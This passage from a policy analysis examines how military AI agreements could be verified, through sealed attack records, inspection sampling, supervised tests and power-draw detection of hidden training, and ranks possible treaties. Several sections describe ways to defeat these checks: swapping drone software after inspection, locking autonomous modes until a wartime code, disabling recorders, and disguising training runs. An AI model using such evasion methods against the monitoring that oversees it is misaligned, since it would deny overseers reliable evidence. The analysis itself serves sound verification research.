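| Satellites | Bases, factories, large drones, big exercises | Small drones in crates, and every drone's mode | None on the count |
| Physical inspection | Size, weapon mounts, sensors, processor | Whether the software uses them to choose targets | The same hardware can change roles in minutes |
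| Code inspection | An autonomous mode in the version on that drone | Other versions, and mistakes in unfamiliar scenes | A new version makes the finding out of date at once |
| Battlefield evidence | Attacks too fast for a person, or more separate groups of drones than the operators could direct | A slow attack that nobody approved | None on past attacks, but the next one may differ |

Altmann expects armed forces to reject code inspections as far too intrusive (*Verification Is Possible*, 2024). Even if they allowed one and it found nothing, they could upload different software soon afterwards. According to an August commentary in Small Wars Journal, armed forces can spread such changes rapidly across units, so one update could invalidate the inspection of a whole fleet.

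Inspectors could not establish how a learned model behaves just by reading its code. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, which experts on both sides can check against agreed standards. AI systems do not yet have an equivalent.

Testing may be harder to hide than code. Gubrud and Altmann argue that effective autonomous weapons need extensive trials in autonomous mode, and that a state could hardly conceal such trials on a large scale. Their argument is plausible for a swarm that has to search a whole region, but less convincing for a small drone in a country already at war, where soldiers can test new software in combat.

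### Why inspections can threaten the inspected

An inspector who reads a drone's targeting code to look for a hidden mode may also learn which camouflage defeats the drone. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this kind of problem is the main obstacle to arms control. A state has to reveal enough to prove it is complying, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage.

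In their model, one state can arm in secret and the other can reward it for not doing so. If rewards in the near future count almost as much as rewards today, a deal can survive when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that one round of cheating succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the value the deal creates, which the other state can offer as a reward. *G* is how much better off a state would be if its cheating succeeded than if it were caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying.

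Suppose λ is 0.1, *S* is 40, *G* is 200 and *k* is 5. The deal then needs a detection chance of at least 31 percent. If spying alone gives 10 percent and inspections would raise that to 50 percent, inspections would meet that requirement. But they may also show the inspecting state how to win a war with smaller losses. If they reveal too much, that state may prefer attacking to keeping the deal, so the state that would be inspected refuses them.

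If a state could cheat by flipping a software switch, cheating could succeed almost immediately, so λ would be close to 1 and early detection would hardly matter. With the other numbers unchanged, no amount of monitoring would sustain the deal. This stretches the model, because Coe and Vaynman assume that λ is small. The gain from flipping a switch may also be small if the rival can quickly flip its own.

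Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in three historical cases. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was still hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not trust Germany without them. The most successful agreement of that period covered large warships, which governments could monitor by spying. During the Cold War, most American–Soviet agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could watch for itself.

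Better sensors don't always make limits easier to verify. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that the same information can be used for both monitoring and spying. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes how this could create a cycle in an AI agreement, where a state that fears spying restricts access, and its rival becomes more uncertain and demands more. Daley wants monitoring systems that separate the evidence of compliance from the secrets around it and let the inspected state check what inspectors collected. He says that whether this could work against a determined government is conjecture.

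### Limits on visible hardware

A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be the easiest rule to check. Inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and mounting points under the wings without knowing anything about the software. Altmann thinks it is too late for such a ban because about 40 countries already have armed drones.

States could still limit the number or size of such vehicles. Altmann suggests borrowing from European agreements on conventional forces, under which governments exchanged photographs and technical details of their weapons, accepted visits to bases and let foreigners observe exercises. These methods have a long record with tanks and artillery. They could probably reveal a build-up of large combat drones, but not whether those drones waited for human approval before attacking. They would also work poorly for small drones, which a unit can assemble from commercial parts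 in a workshop.

### Sealed engagement records

Since inspectors can't establish what a drone will do next, Gubrud and Altmann propose checking what it has already done. Every attack by a remotely operated weapon would leave a sealed record:

1. The operator's console records the video that the operator saw, the commands, a view of the operator's hands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
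2. Software computes a hash of this record. A hash is a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed even one bit of the record, and nobody can reconstruct the record from it.
3. A "glass box", a device whose design is open to all parties, stores the hash with the time of the order to fire. It sends both to a second box on the weapon, which separately records the time of the shot and a hash of the weapon's own data. The order has to come before the shot.
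4. An international organisation collects the hashes during regular inspections, while the armed forces keep the records.
5. Months later, when the records have lost most of their military value, the organisation asks for some of them. It computes the hashes again and checks that they match.

This design avoids much of the secrecy problem, because a spy who stole every hash would learn nothing useful. It also partly addresses the concern raised by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which called arms control for AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

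Armed forces already record many remote attacks, and hashing is widely used. But there appears to be no published trial of the whole system. Altmann wrote in 2024 that engineers still had to develop and test the boxes, and that researchers needed to study systematically how a state might cheat.

The design is weakest for the drones that Russia and Ukraine use most. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its box, so Altmann suggests that it send its data to the console before impact, but jamming can prevent that. If an operator selects one truck and the software switches to another after the link fails, the surviving record may show only the operator's lawful choice.

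A matching hash also proves only that nobody has altered the record since the system sealed it, and that record might show an operator pressing a button after half a second's thought. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 would have passed an audit that checked for a human decision, because people gave the order to fire.

### How many records would inspectors need to check?

Suppose an army holds 1,000 engagement records, and 10 of them show attacks that no person approved. Inspectors choose 100 at random. The chance that they miss all 10 is

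(900/1000) × (899/999) × … × (891/991) ≈ 0.35

They therefore have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one violation. To raise that to 95 percent, they would have to check about 260 records. If there were only one violation, they would have only a 10 percent chance of finding it by checking 100 records.

Inspectors are more likely to find violations if they know where to look. Suppose battlefield evidence points to 50 suspiciously fast attacks, which include five of the violations. Checking the records of 20 of those attacks, chosen at random, would find at least one violation about 93 percent of the time.

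But none of this helps if the army switched off the recorder for the 10 illegal attacks. The archive would then contain only lawful engagements, and inspectors could read every record without finding anything wrong. The mathematics measures only how well inspectors search the archive, so it can't detect missing records.

Counting drones would help only a little in finding unrecorded attacks. Suppose an army started with 1,500 single-use drones, has 300 left and holds records of 1,000 attacks, which leaves 200 drones to account for. If jamming and crashes normally destroy about that many, inspectors couldn't tell whether 10 of them had been used in unrecorded attacks. They would need other evidence of an attack, such as wreckage, a witness or the enemy's video, before they could ask the army for the missing record. Failing to produce the record could itself count as a violation, but the army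 would probably blame a broken recorder.

### Supervised tests

Foreign observers could also test a drone in flight by showing it realistic targets while its operator withholds approval to attack. The drone would fail the test if it attacked, but if it didn't, the observers would know only how one version had behaved in those scenarios.

Software can also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A drone could similarly keep its autonomous mode locked until it received a wartime code.

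Inspectors could take a hash of the approved software and later compare it with hashes of the software on randomly chosen drones. They would need a trusted way to read what each drone was really running, and the army could still replace the software after they left. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests adapting secure devices meant for AI chips to military systems. If the devices only reported what a weapon did, its owner could stop cooperating at any moment. Devices that could also block forbidden actions would provide a much stronger guarantee, but few generals would accept them if they might fail in battle or an enemy might learn to control them.

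### Accounting for chips and computing

Large models leave more physical evidence than a drone's settings, because companies train them in data centres that use thousands of expensive chips and a great deal of electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors might use this evidence. They would first locate the data centres and count the chips. Operators would declare what they had run, and inspectors would repeat samples of that work on computers that both sides trusted. Power meters could help show whether the declared work accounted for all the computing. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies would provide separate evidence, especially about hidden sites.

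Baker and colleagues think states could eventually be confident in such a system, but when they wrote, many of the technologies it needs did not exist or had not faced serious attempts to defeat them. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published false-alarm rates for detecting AI training from power use, though researchers have since begun to publish them.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They could tell training from ordinary use of a model and from other computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models their software had not seen. The hardest disguise they tried cut detection to between 48 and 88 percent, depending on the model, but an extra rule raised it to at least 98 percent.

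Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a different approach that needs no examples of forbidden work. He recorded a chip's supply current during permitted work, then flagged anything that looked different from that recording. The system caught all 188 episodes of hidden training on the test day, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That rate is very good for one chip, but 10,000 monitored chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. The test model was also tiny by current standards. If the original recording was wrong in certain ways, the system could miss every episode without raising an alarm, so inspectors would have to control that recording.

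Probes on individual chips need close access. A power meter on a whole data centre would be less intrusive, but *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests this approach only on simulated data. The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs and, over a day, at least 87 percent of runs that used the best disguise the study found. In small experiments, that disguise required roughly two to four times as much computing for the same result. The method can also mistake other loads with a similar rhythm for training.

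Detecting training is easier than measuring how much of it took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work a power reading might fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 116 percent of what the machine could do at its declared settings. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs faster. It fell to about 6 percent under the strictest conditions, which included letting inspectors repeat the declared work. Even that calculation assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work took place.

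### Why small targeting software escapes

Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise recommends excluding computers that could not support a large training run, partly to spare people who pose little risk.

Training targeting software for a drone may take far less computing power than training a large model. Suppose a company trains a large model on 4,000 chips for 100 days, while a military laboratory uses eight chips for five days to train a vision model that recognises tanks. The company uses 400,000 chip-days and the laboratory 40, one ten-thousandth as much. A limit low enough to cover the laboratory would also cover a great many universities, hospitals and small businesses.

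Monitoring large training runs may also miss military use of large models. Inspectors could have watched Anthropic train Claude without learning that the Pentagon would later use it in Maven. An army can adapt an existing model with much less computing power than it took to train, and copy it onto a classified network. Computing limits therefore suit a rule about who may develop very powerful models better than a rule about which targets armed forces may choose.

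### Is partial verification enough?

Governments often accept imperfect verification, or none. AMC Insights (2026), a publication of Uppsala University in Sweden, reports that nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight. Gubrud and Altmann point to the bans on expanding bullets and on fragments that X-rays can't detect, which states regularly respect without inspections. But armies gain little from breaking those bans.

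Under Coe and Vaynman's condition, the deal in the earlier example would need no monitoring if successful cheating were worth 50 instead of 200, because the expected gain would only just cover the cost. A rule can work with weak verification when cheating brings little gain or when only a large violation would make a difference. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that records, routine inspections and intelligence would together be enough to deter cheating. That seems too optimistic for a drone whose autonomous mode lets it get through jamming.

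| Rule | Best check | Would partial verification be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on large armed drones | Satellites, visits, exchanged data | Probably |
| A person approves each attack by a large reusable drone | Sealed records and audits | Possibly, if the recorders work and inspectors can find missing records |
| The same rule for small single-use drones | Wreckage, video, counts of drones | Probably not in a war with heavy jamming |
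| Advance notice of very large training runs | Chip counts, power meters, intelligence | Possibly, as a warning |
| A person reviews each target that software recommends | Records on classified networks | Probably not, since they show approval but not judgement |
| No nuclear launch without a person's decision | Almost none | Perhaps, because a state gains little by cheating |

Advance notice of a training run is a modest aim because both countries could keep building models. Daley argues that it could still reduce the danger of surprise, as long as neither government believes that a small lead would bring permanent dominance. Inspectors would also have to discover a secret run before its owner copies the finished model, because after that they can't take the model back.

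Someone also has to act on the evidence, and governments may be as reluctant to demand inspections of each other as they have been under the chemical weapons treaty. A June article in AMC Insights (2026) therefore proposes that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to accuse another. This would remove one political obstacle, but if false alarms were common, inspectors would be sent to compliant laboratories and governments would soon stop letting them in.

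How much doubt about compliance to accept is a political choice. Daley recalls that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not say which number was right. The two governments failed to agree on a complete ban, and later that year they signed a treaty that did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspections.

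## Which standards could be agreed next?

The United States, China and Russia are most likely to accept rules that do not restrict their weapons. They would give up little by agreeing on a procedure for encounters between uncrewed ships, or by promising in writing that people will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Compulsory testing or a ban on some autonomous weapons would probably prevent more harm, but the three governments would have to give up speed or weapons they want.

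The table words six possible agreements roughly as a treaty or joint statement might.

| Agreement | What each party would promise | Check it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | An authorised person decides on each use of nuclear weapons at the time; no software makes or triggers that decision | Almost none is possible |
| Encounters and incidents | Keep uncrewed craft at a safe distance from the other side's forces; report any shot, collision or loss of control within an hour | Radar, video and logs from both sides |
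| Testing and review | Independent testers and lawyers examine a system before units receive it, and again when new software changes how it selects or recommends targets | Exchange of written procedures, perhaps observers |
| Ban and rules | No autonomous weapon that targets people or has effects its user can't predict; others attack only objects that are military by nature, within limits on area and time | Wreckage, video, sealed records of attacks |
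| Most capable models | Announce training runs above an agreed amount of computing; give no such model authority to start an attack, including a cyberattack | Chip counts and power meters for training; hardly any for use |
| Treaty among willing states | The same ban and rules, plus no making, buying, hosting or selling of banned weapons | Yearly reports and outside researchers |

Some of these ideas come from Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's *AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021), which lists confidence-building measures for military AI and the drawbacks of each, without endorsing any.

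### Human control of nuclear launch

The United States and China accepted the substance of this rule in Lima in 2024, and Russia's doctrine already reserves the decision to its president. All three could therefore sign it without changing their launch plans. Britain and France would probably join, since they made a similar promise in 2022. According to United Nations records, both voted against Mexico's General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2025. But other countries wrote that text, and nuclear powers may prefer to write their own.

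Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief from 2021 to 2023, would add a pledge by the United States and China not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. His proposal appears in Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, which collects essays by American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue. Horowitz and Scharre also discuss keeping crews aboard any recoverable vehicle that carries nuclear weapons, such as a bomber. Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, would probably not be covered by that rule because it isn't designed to be recovered.

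A ban on automatic retaliation could make a first strike more tempting. Without a machine they trust to strike back, leaders who expect to die before giving the order may launch on an ambiguous alarm instead of waiting it out. But Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, reassured leaders that they could retaliate while reportedly leaving the last step to officers, so the ban would allow it. Missile submarines that can survive a first strike offer the same reassurance. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states more confident in their ability to retaliate should be less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces.

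The rule would not cover the information given to the person who decides. A second sentence could add the check that Petrov had in 1983 by requiring warning from two kinds of sensor before anyone recommends a launch.

### Encounters and incidents

The United States and the Soviet Union tried both parts of this agreement during the Cold War. In the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed about half a day to receive and decode a long message from Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed on a hotline, which began as a teletype link. They first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Johnson told Moscow over the line that aircraft leaving US carriers were going to the ship's aid. This removed one possible misunderstanding, though nobody can show that the Soviet Union would otherwise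 have reacted with force.

A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for how American and Soviet ships and aircraft behaved. In May 1967 an American destroyer had collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. The agreement banned crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and naval officers met every year to review complaints. American naval officials reported fewer dangerous encounters afterwards, though better relations in the early 1970s may explain part of the improvement. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The agreement didn't prevent deliberate acts. In 1988 two Soviet warships bumped two American ones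 in the Black Sea in a dispute over territorial waters.

Horowitz and Scharre propose a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Its main practical advantage is that a foreign navy can see how close a drone came, even if it can't read the drone's code. They also suggest markings that show how autonomous a craft is, areas closed to autonomous systems, and public declarations that a drone will fire only if someone fires at it first. The markings would be useful only if states had good reason to mark their craft truthfully. The closed areas would be hard to negotiate because accidents are most dangerous in disputed territory.

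The United States and China have already announced a channel for AI incidents. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a fuller arrangement, with shared definitions, routine exchanges, notification and a joint review after an incident. Russia and the United States could add rules for uncrewed craft to their 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. The collision of a Russian fighter with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea in March 2023 gave them a reason to do so. Japan and the Philippines would probably support such rules because rival forces often meet near their coasts.

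Kahl would go further and require a person to approve any use of weapons in routine peacetime encounters. This rule would need an exception for ships' defensive guns.

Rules of this kind have a poor record between the United States and China. The two countries signed agreements on such encounters in 1998 and 2014, yet the incidents continued. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky intercepts by Chinese aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023. Chinese officials have compared safety rules to seat belts for speeding drivers, because they would rather American forces stayed away from China's coast. But those intercepts were mostly deliberate, and rules for drones would also cover encounters that neither government ordered. There is also some interest within the Chinese military, where Senior Colonel Zhou Bo called in 2020 for confidence-building measures that included military AI and cited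 the 1972 agreement as an example.

Many details still need work. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to study the idea. One participant in the project's workshop thought people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for autonomous systems that day than in all the time before.

### Testing and review

Governments have often promised to test military AI without saying who should do the testing or when they must repeat it. An agreement on testing would settle both points. It would also cover decision-support software such as Maven, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out. Many of the states that endorsed the A Coruña declaration would probably support such an agreement.

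The American position has changed most. In 2024 the United States backed a UN committee text on responsible military AI that only Russia and North Korea opposed, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later it voted against the next text, and by then Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon's testing office cut by about half. But Bessent expects to exchange testing methods with China, and Congress could also act alone. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgment in military AI (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*), but neither has passed.

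China already requires performance and operational tests, so it could probably accept written procedures, though it might resist foreign observers. Russia would have to change more, because many of its drones reach the front outside the Defence Ministry's acceptance process. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* argues that getting the United States and China to give up military AI is unachievable, and recommends that they develop common expectations about how rigorously they test systems before fielding them.

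Helping a rival test its weapons may help it build better ones. Horowitz and Scharre say governments would have to weigh this against the danger of a rival's accidents. In the earlier example, a rival that tests fully instead of fielding early reduces the other state's expected accident losses by 9 points. Sharing test methods is therefore worthwhile unless the rival's better weapons add more than 9 points to that state's losses.

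Governments can also limit the risk by sharing their procedures but not their code or results. In the early 1960s American officials publicly described the new locks on their nuclear weapons, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would adopt something similar, and they could do this without revealing the unlock codes.

### A ban on some autonomous weapons, with rules for the rest

The ICRC's proposal would limit what a weapon's software may search for. A drone would be allowed to search for tanks and attack one, even though the crew might die, but not to search for human figures. The proposal has wide support, at least as a subject for negotiation. In October 2026, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But opposition from large arms producers, including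 the United States and Russia, weakened the two-year mandate for more talks that followed in Geneva, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

China has favoured a ban so narrow that it would cover almost no weapons that militaries want. Some Chinese experts would go further. In the Sisson collection, Sun Chenghao, a member of the dialogue, calls for the major powers to agree on military uses of AI that are "strictly off limits". He also warns that human supervision of these systems is often symbolic.

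The ICRC's ban would take a valuable capability away from armies that face heavy jamming. Drones in Ukraine chase individual soldiers as well as vehicles, and neither side is likely to give up software that lets a drone finish such an attack alone. The loss would be smaller than it first appears, because the ban would still allow drones that search for tanks. A drone also might not count as autonomous under the definition that the Geneva experts adopted if an operator picked out a particular soldier before the radio link failed. That reading would make the ban easier to accept, but it would also leave soldiers and civilians exposed when the software switches to the wrong person.

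### Limits on the most capable models

This agreement needs separate promises about training and use, because inspectors who detect a large training run can't tell what an army will later do with the model. The promise about use would put Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding into writing, but without his word "major", so that it covers any attack.

China called for restrictions on AI at the UN Security Council in September, while the American representative rejected global governance of the technology, the Russian news site CNews reports. Trump said after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", but he ruled out any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd. He also said that "whoever wins SI wins", a view that makes a limit on training harder to agree.

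Russia has promoted its own AI resolution, which a UN committee adopted in November by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Its sponsors want to prevent a few companies and countries from monopolising AI, but they left out military uses. Russia trains few large models, so it would lose little directly from a limit on them, but it would probably still object to one that preserved the American lead. Countries without large models of their own might support a limit for safety reasons, although some would also fear that it would preserve that lead.

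Advance notice of large training runs is a more realistic first step than a cap on them. Under either rule, a government that hid a run might gain a lead before anyone noticed. But a country that kept a promise to give notice would lose only the secrecy of its run and could still train the model.

### A treaty without the major powers

Supporters of a landmine ban left the CCW process in the 1990s after its members agreed only on weaker rules. They signed their own treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. About 160 states now belong, but the United States, China and Russia never joined.

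Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in them has almost stopped. The Landmine Monitor, which campaigners produce, recorded about 25 casualties a day in 1999 and nine a day in 2013. The treaty and the money it brought for clearance probably explain part of the fall, but some wars also ended in those years. New wars have since pushed the number back up to more than 6,000 casualties in 2024, or about 17 a day.

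The effect on countries outside the treaty has been weaker and easier to reverse. President Obama restricted American use of landmines to the Korean peninsula in 2014. Trump dropped that restriction in 2020, Biden restored it in 2022, and in November 2024 Biden approved sending mines to Ukraine. Russia has mined large parts of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, decided in 2025 to leave the treaty.

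The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions has a similar record. By the end of 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stocks. Textron, the last American manufacturer, said in 2016 that it would stop making the weapons, partly because of the political climate. But the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, both sides in that war have used them, and Lithuania left the treaty in 2025.

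A treaty on autonomous weapons could have the same members and limits as the mine ban treaty. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and other states that want faster progress could negotiate one outside the CCW or adopt one by vote in the General Assembly, though many of their supporters may prefer to wait until the mandate for the CCW talks in Geneva ends. Hiebert wants middle powers to prepare rules now and keep them until the major powers see their value. A treaty would probably put less pressure on manufacturers than the mine ban did, because drone parts and vision software have many civilian customers.

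Members could also end up weaker than a neighbour that refuses to join, which is why countries near Russia left the landmine treaty. A ban limited to weapons that target people would reduce that problem, since members could keep autonomous defences against missiles and tanks. Like the cluster munitions treaty, it could also let members fight alongside allies that haven't joined. A country that expects an invasion may still decide that joining would weaken it too much.

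### The case against limits

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose AI arms control altogether. They expect China to break any agreement, and cite its record on trade, Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations during the Cold War. They argue that American courts and companies would make the United States comply while Chinese officials ignored the same rules. They also think China favours regulation because it is behind and wants to slow the leader. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips and move as fast as possible to keep its military lead, because they think a rival that expects to lose is less likely to start a war.

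Cheating is a serious problem for the stricter agreements. In the worked example, a state that tests while its rival rushes loses 31 points on average, compared with 20 if both rush. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme shows how thoroughly a government can break a ban it helped create. Dodge and Hochberg offer less evidence about AI, and they base their claims about China's intentions mainly on its behaviour in trade and technology. They also say that computing time cannot be inspected, although experiments have since detected training from a chip's power use. They say that Claude largely wrote the section containing the claim about inspection, and that they edited it.

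An agreement can also discourage dishonesty because, as Lawfare points out, states can lie more easily when there are no agreed rules for others to cite against them. A democracy that catches a rival cheating can leave the agreement, as the United States did with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019.

A treaty would probably burden open societies more. Journalists exposed much of what went wrong at Minab, but they could not investigate a Chinese strike in the same way. Such reporting would therefore provide evidence of treaty violations by only one side. This is a good reason to prefer rules that each side can check with its own sensors, such as a minimum distance between ships.

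The argument that a lead deters war is stronger for visible forces than for software. Thousands of drones on Taiwan might discourage an invasion because Chinese planners could count them. If the advantage lies in a targeting model, its owner has to keep it secret or risk helping the enemy counter it. Horowitz and Scharre warn that as military strength depends more on software, governments may find it harder to judge each other's strength and could miscalculate. A country that sees itself falling further behind might also decide to fight sooner.

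### Restraint through threatened sabotage

States might hold each other back without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a version of this called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Fujimoto and Benz describe it as a form of deterrence in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Spies or hackers might first spoil a training run. If that failed, a rival could attack the power supply or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centre. A government that expected this would have less reason to make such a bid.

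The idea doesn't require trust, and intelligence agencies already have some of the tools. But critics, including researchers at RAND, doubt that the threat would be as dependable as nuclear retaliation. Governments would have to agree, at least roughly, on what counts as a bid for dominance. The saboteur would have to find the project in time and do lasting damage, while the project's owner could hide sites and keep copies of the model. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States could also start the war the threat was meant to prevent.

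Earlier sabotage campaigns support these doubts. Sabotage can delay a programme, but it can also drive it into secrecy. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its nuclear weapons effort in secret.

The threat of sabotage would also fail to restrain most military AI development, because no rival could find and destroy every small laboratory able to train a drone's vision model. It might restrain a few enormous training projects, but even then it would be safer for governments to announce large training runs, because a rival would be less likely to mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance.

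### Two rankings

The ranks below are judgements. Feasibility means the chance that the necessary states will accept an agreement by the end of 2028. For the treaty among willing states, only those states need to accept. Risk removed means the reduction in harm if every member complied.

| Agreement | Feasibility | Risk removed | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters and incidents | 1 | 4 | It builds on existing agreements, but covers only some routes to war |
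| Nuclear launch | 2 | 5 | Leaders already want to keep this decision |
| Treaty among willing states | 3 | 6 | The three main developers would stay outside |
| Testing and review | 4 | 1 | It covers every kind of system, but slows all of them |
| Ban and rules | 5 | 2 | It restricts weapons that armies at war want |
| Most capable models | 6 | 3 | The gains from cheating could be very large |

Testing ranks first for reducing risk because people approved the shots or strikes in the worst documented cases, including the Patriot's downing of a Tornado and the strike on the school in Minab, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have applied. Independent testing might have led to a fix for the Patriot's classification rules if people had acted on the results, and a serious trial of the targeting process used in the Minab strike might have found that its database was out of date.

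The rank of limits on the most capable models is the least certain. These limits could remove more risk than anything else in the table if such models make cyberattacks or military planning much more dangerous, but they might remove very little if armed forces can do as much damage with smaller models. Someone who worried mainly about nuclear war would rank the agreements on encounters and nuclear launch higher.

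A diplomat with limited time has to consider both columns. A 60 percent chance of an agreement that removes 5 percent of the risk reduces risk as much, on average, as a 10 percent chance of one that removes 30 percent. Governments can pursue several agreements at once, but an easy one may reduce the pressure for a harder one. Horowitz and Scharre raise this concern about a broad code of conduct. Rules for encounters are less likely to have that effect because they give naval officers specific duties and a reason to keep meeting.
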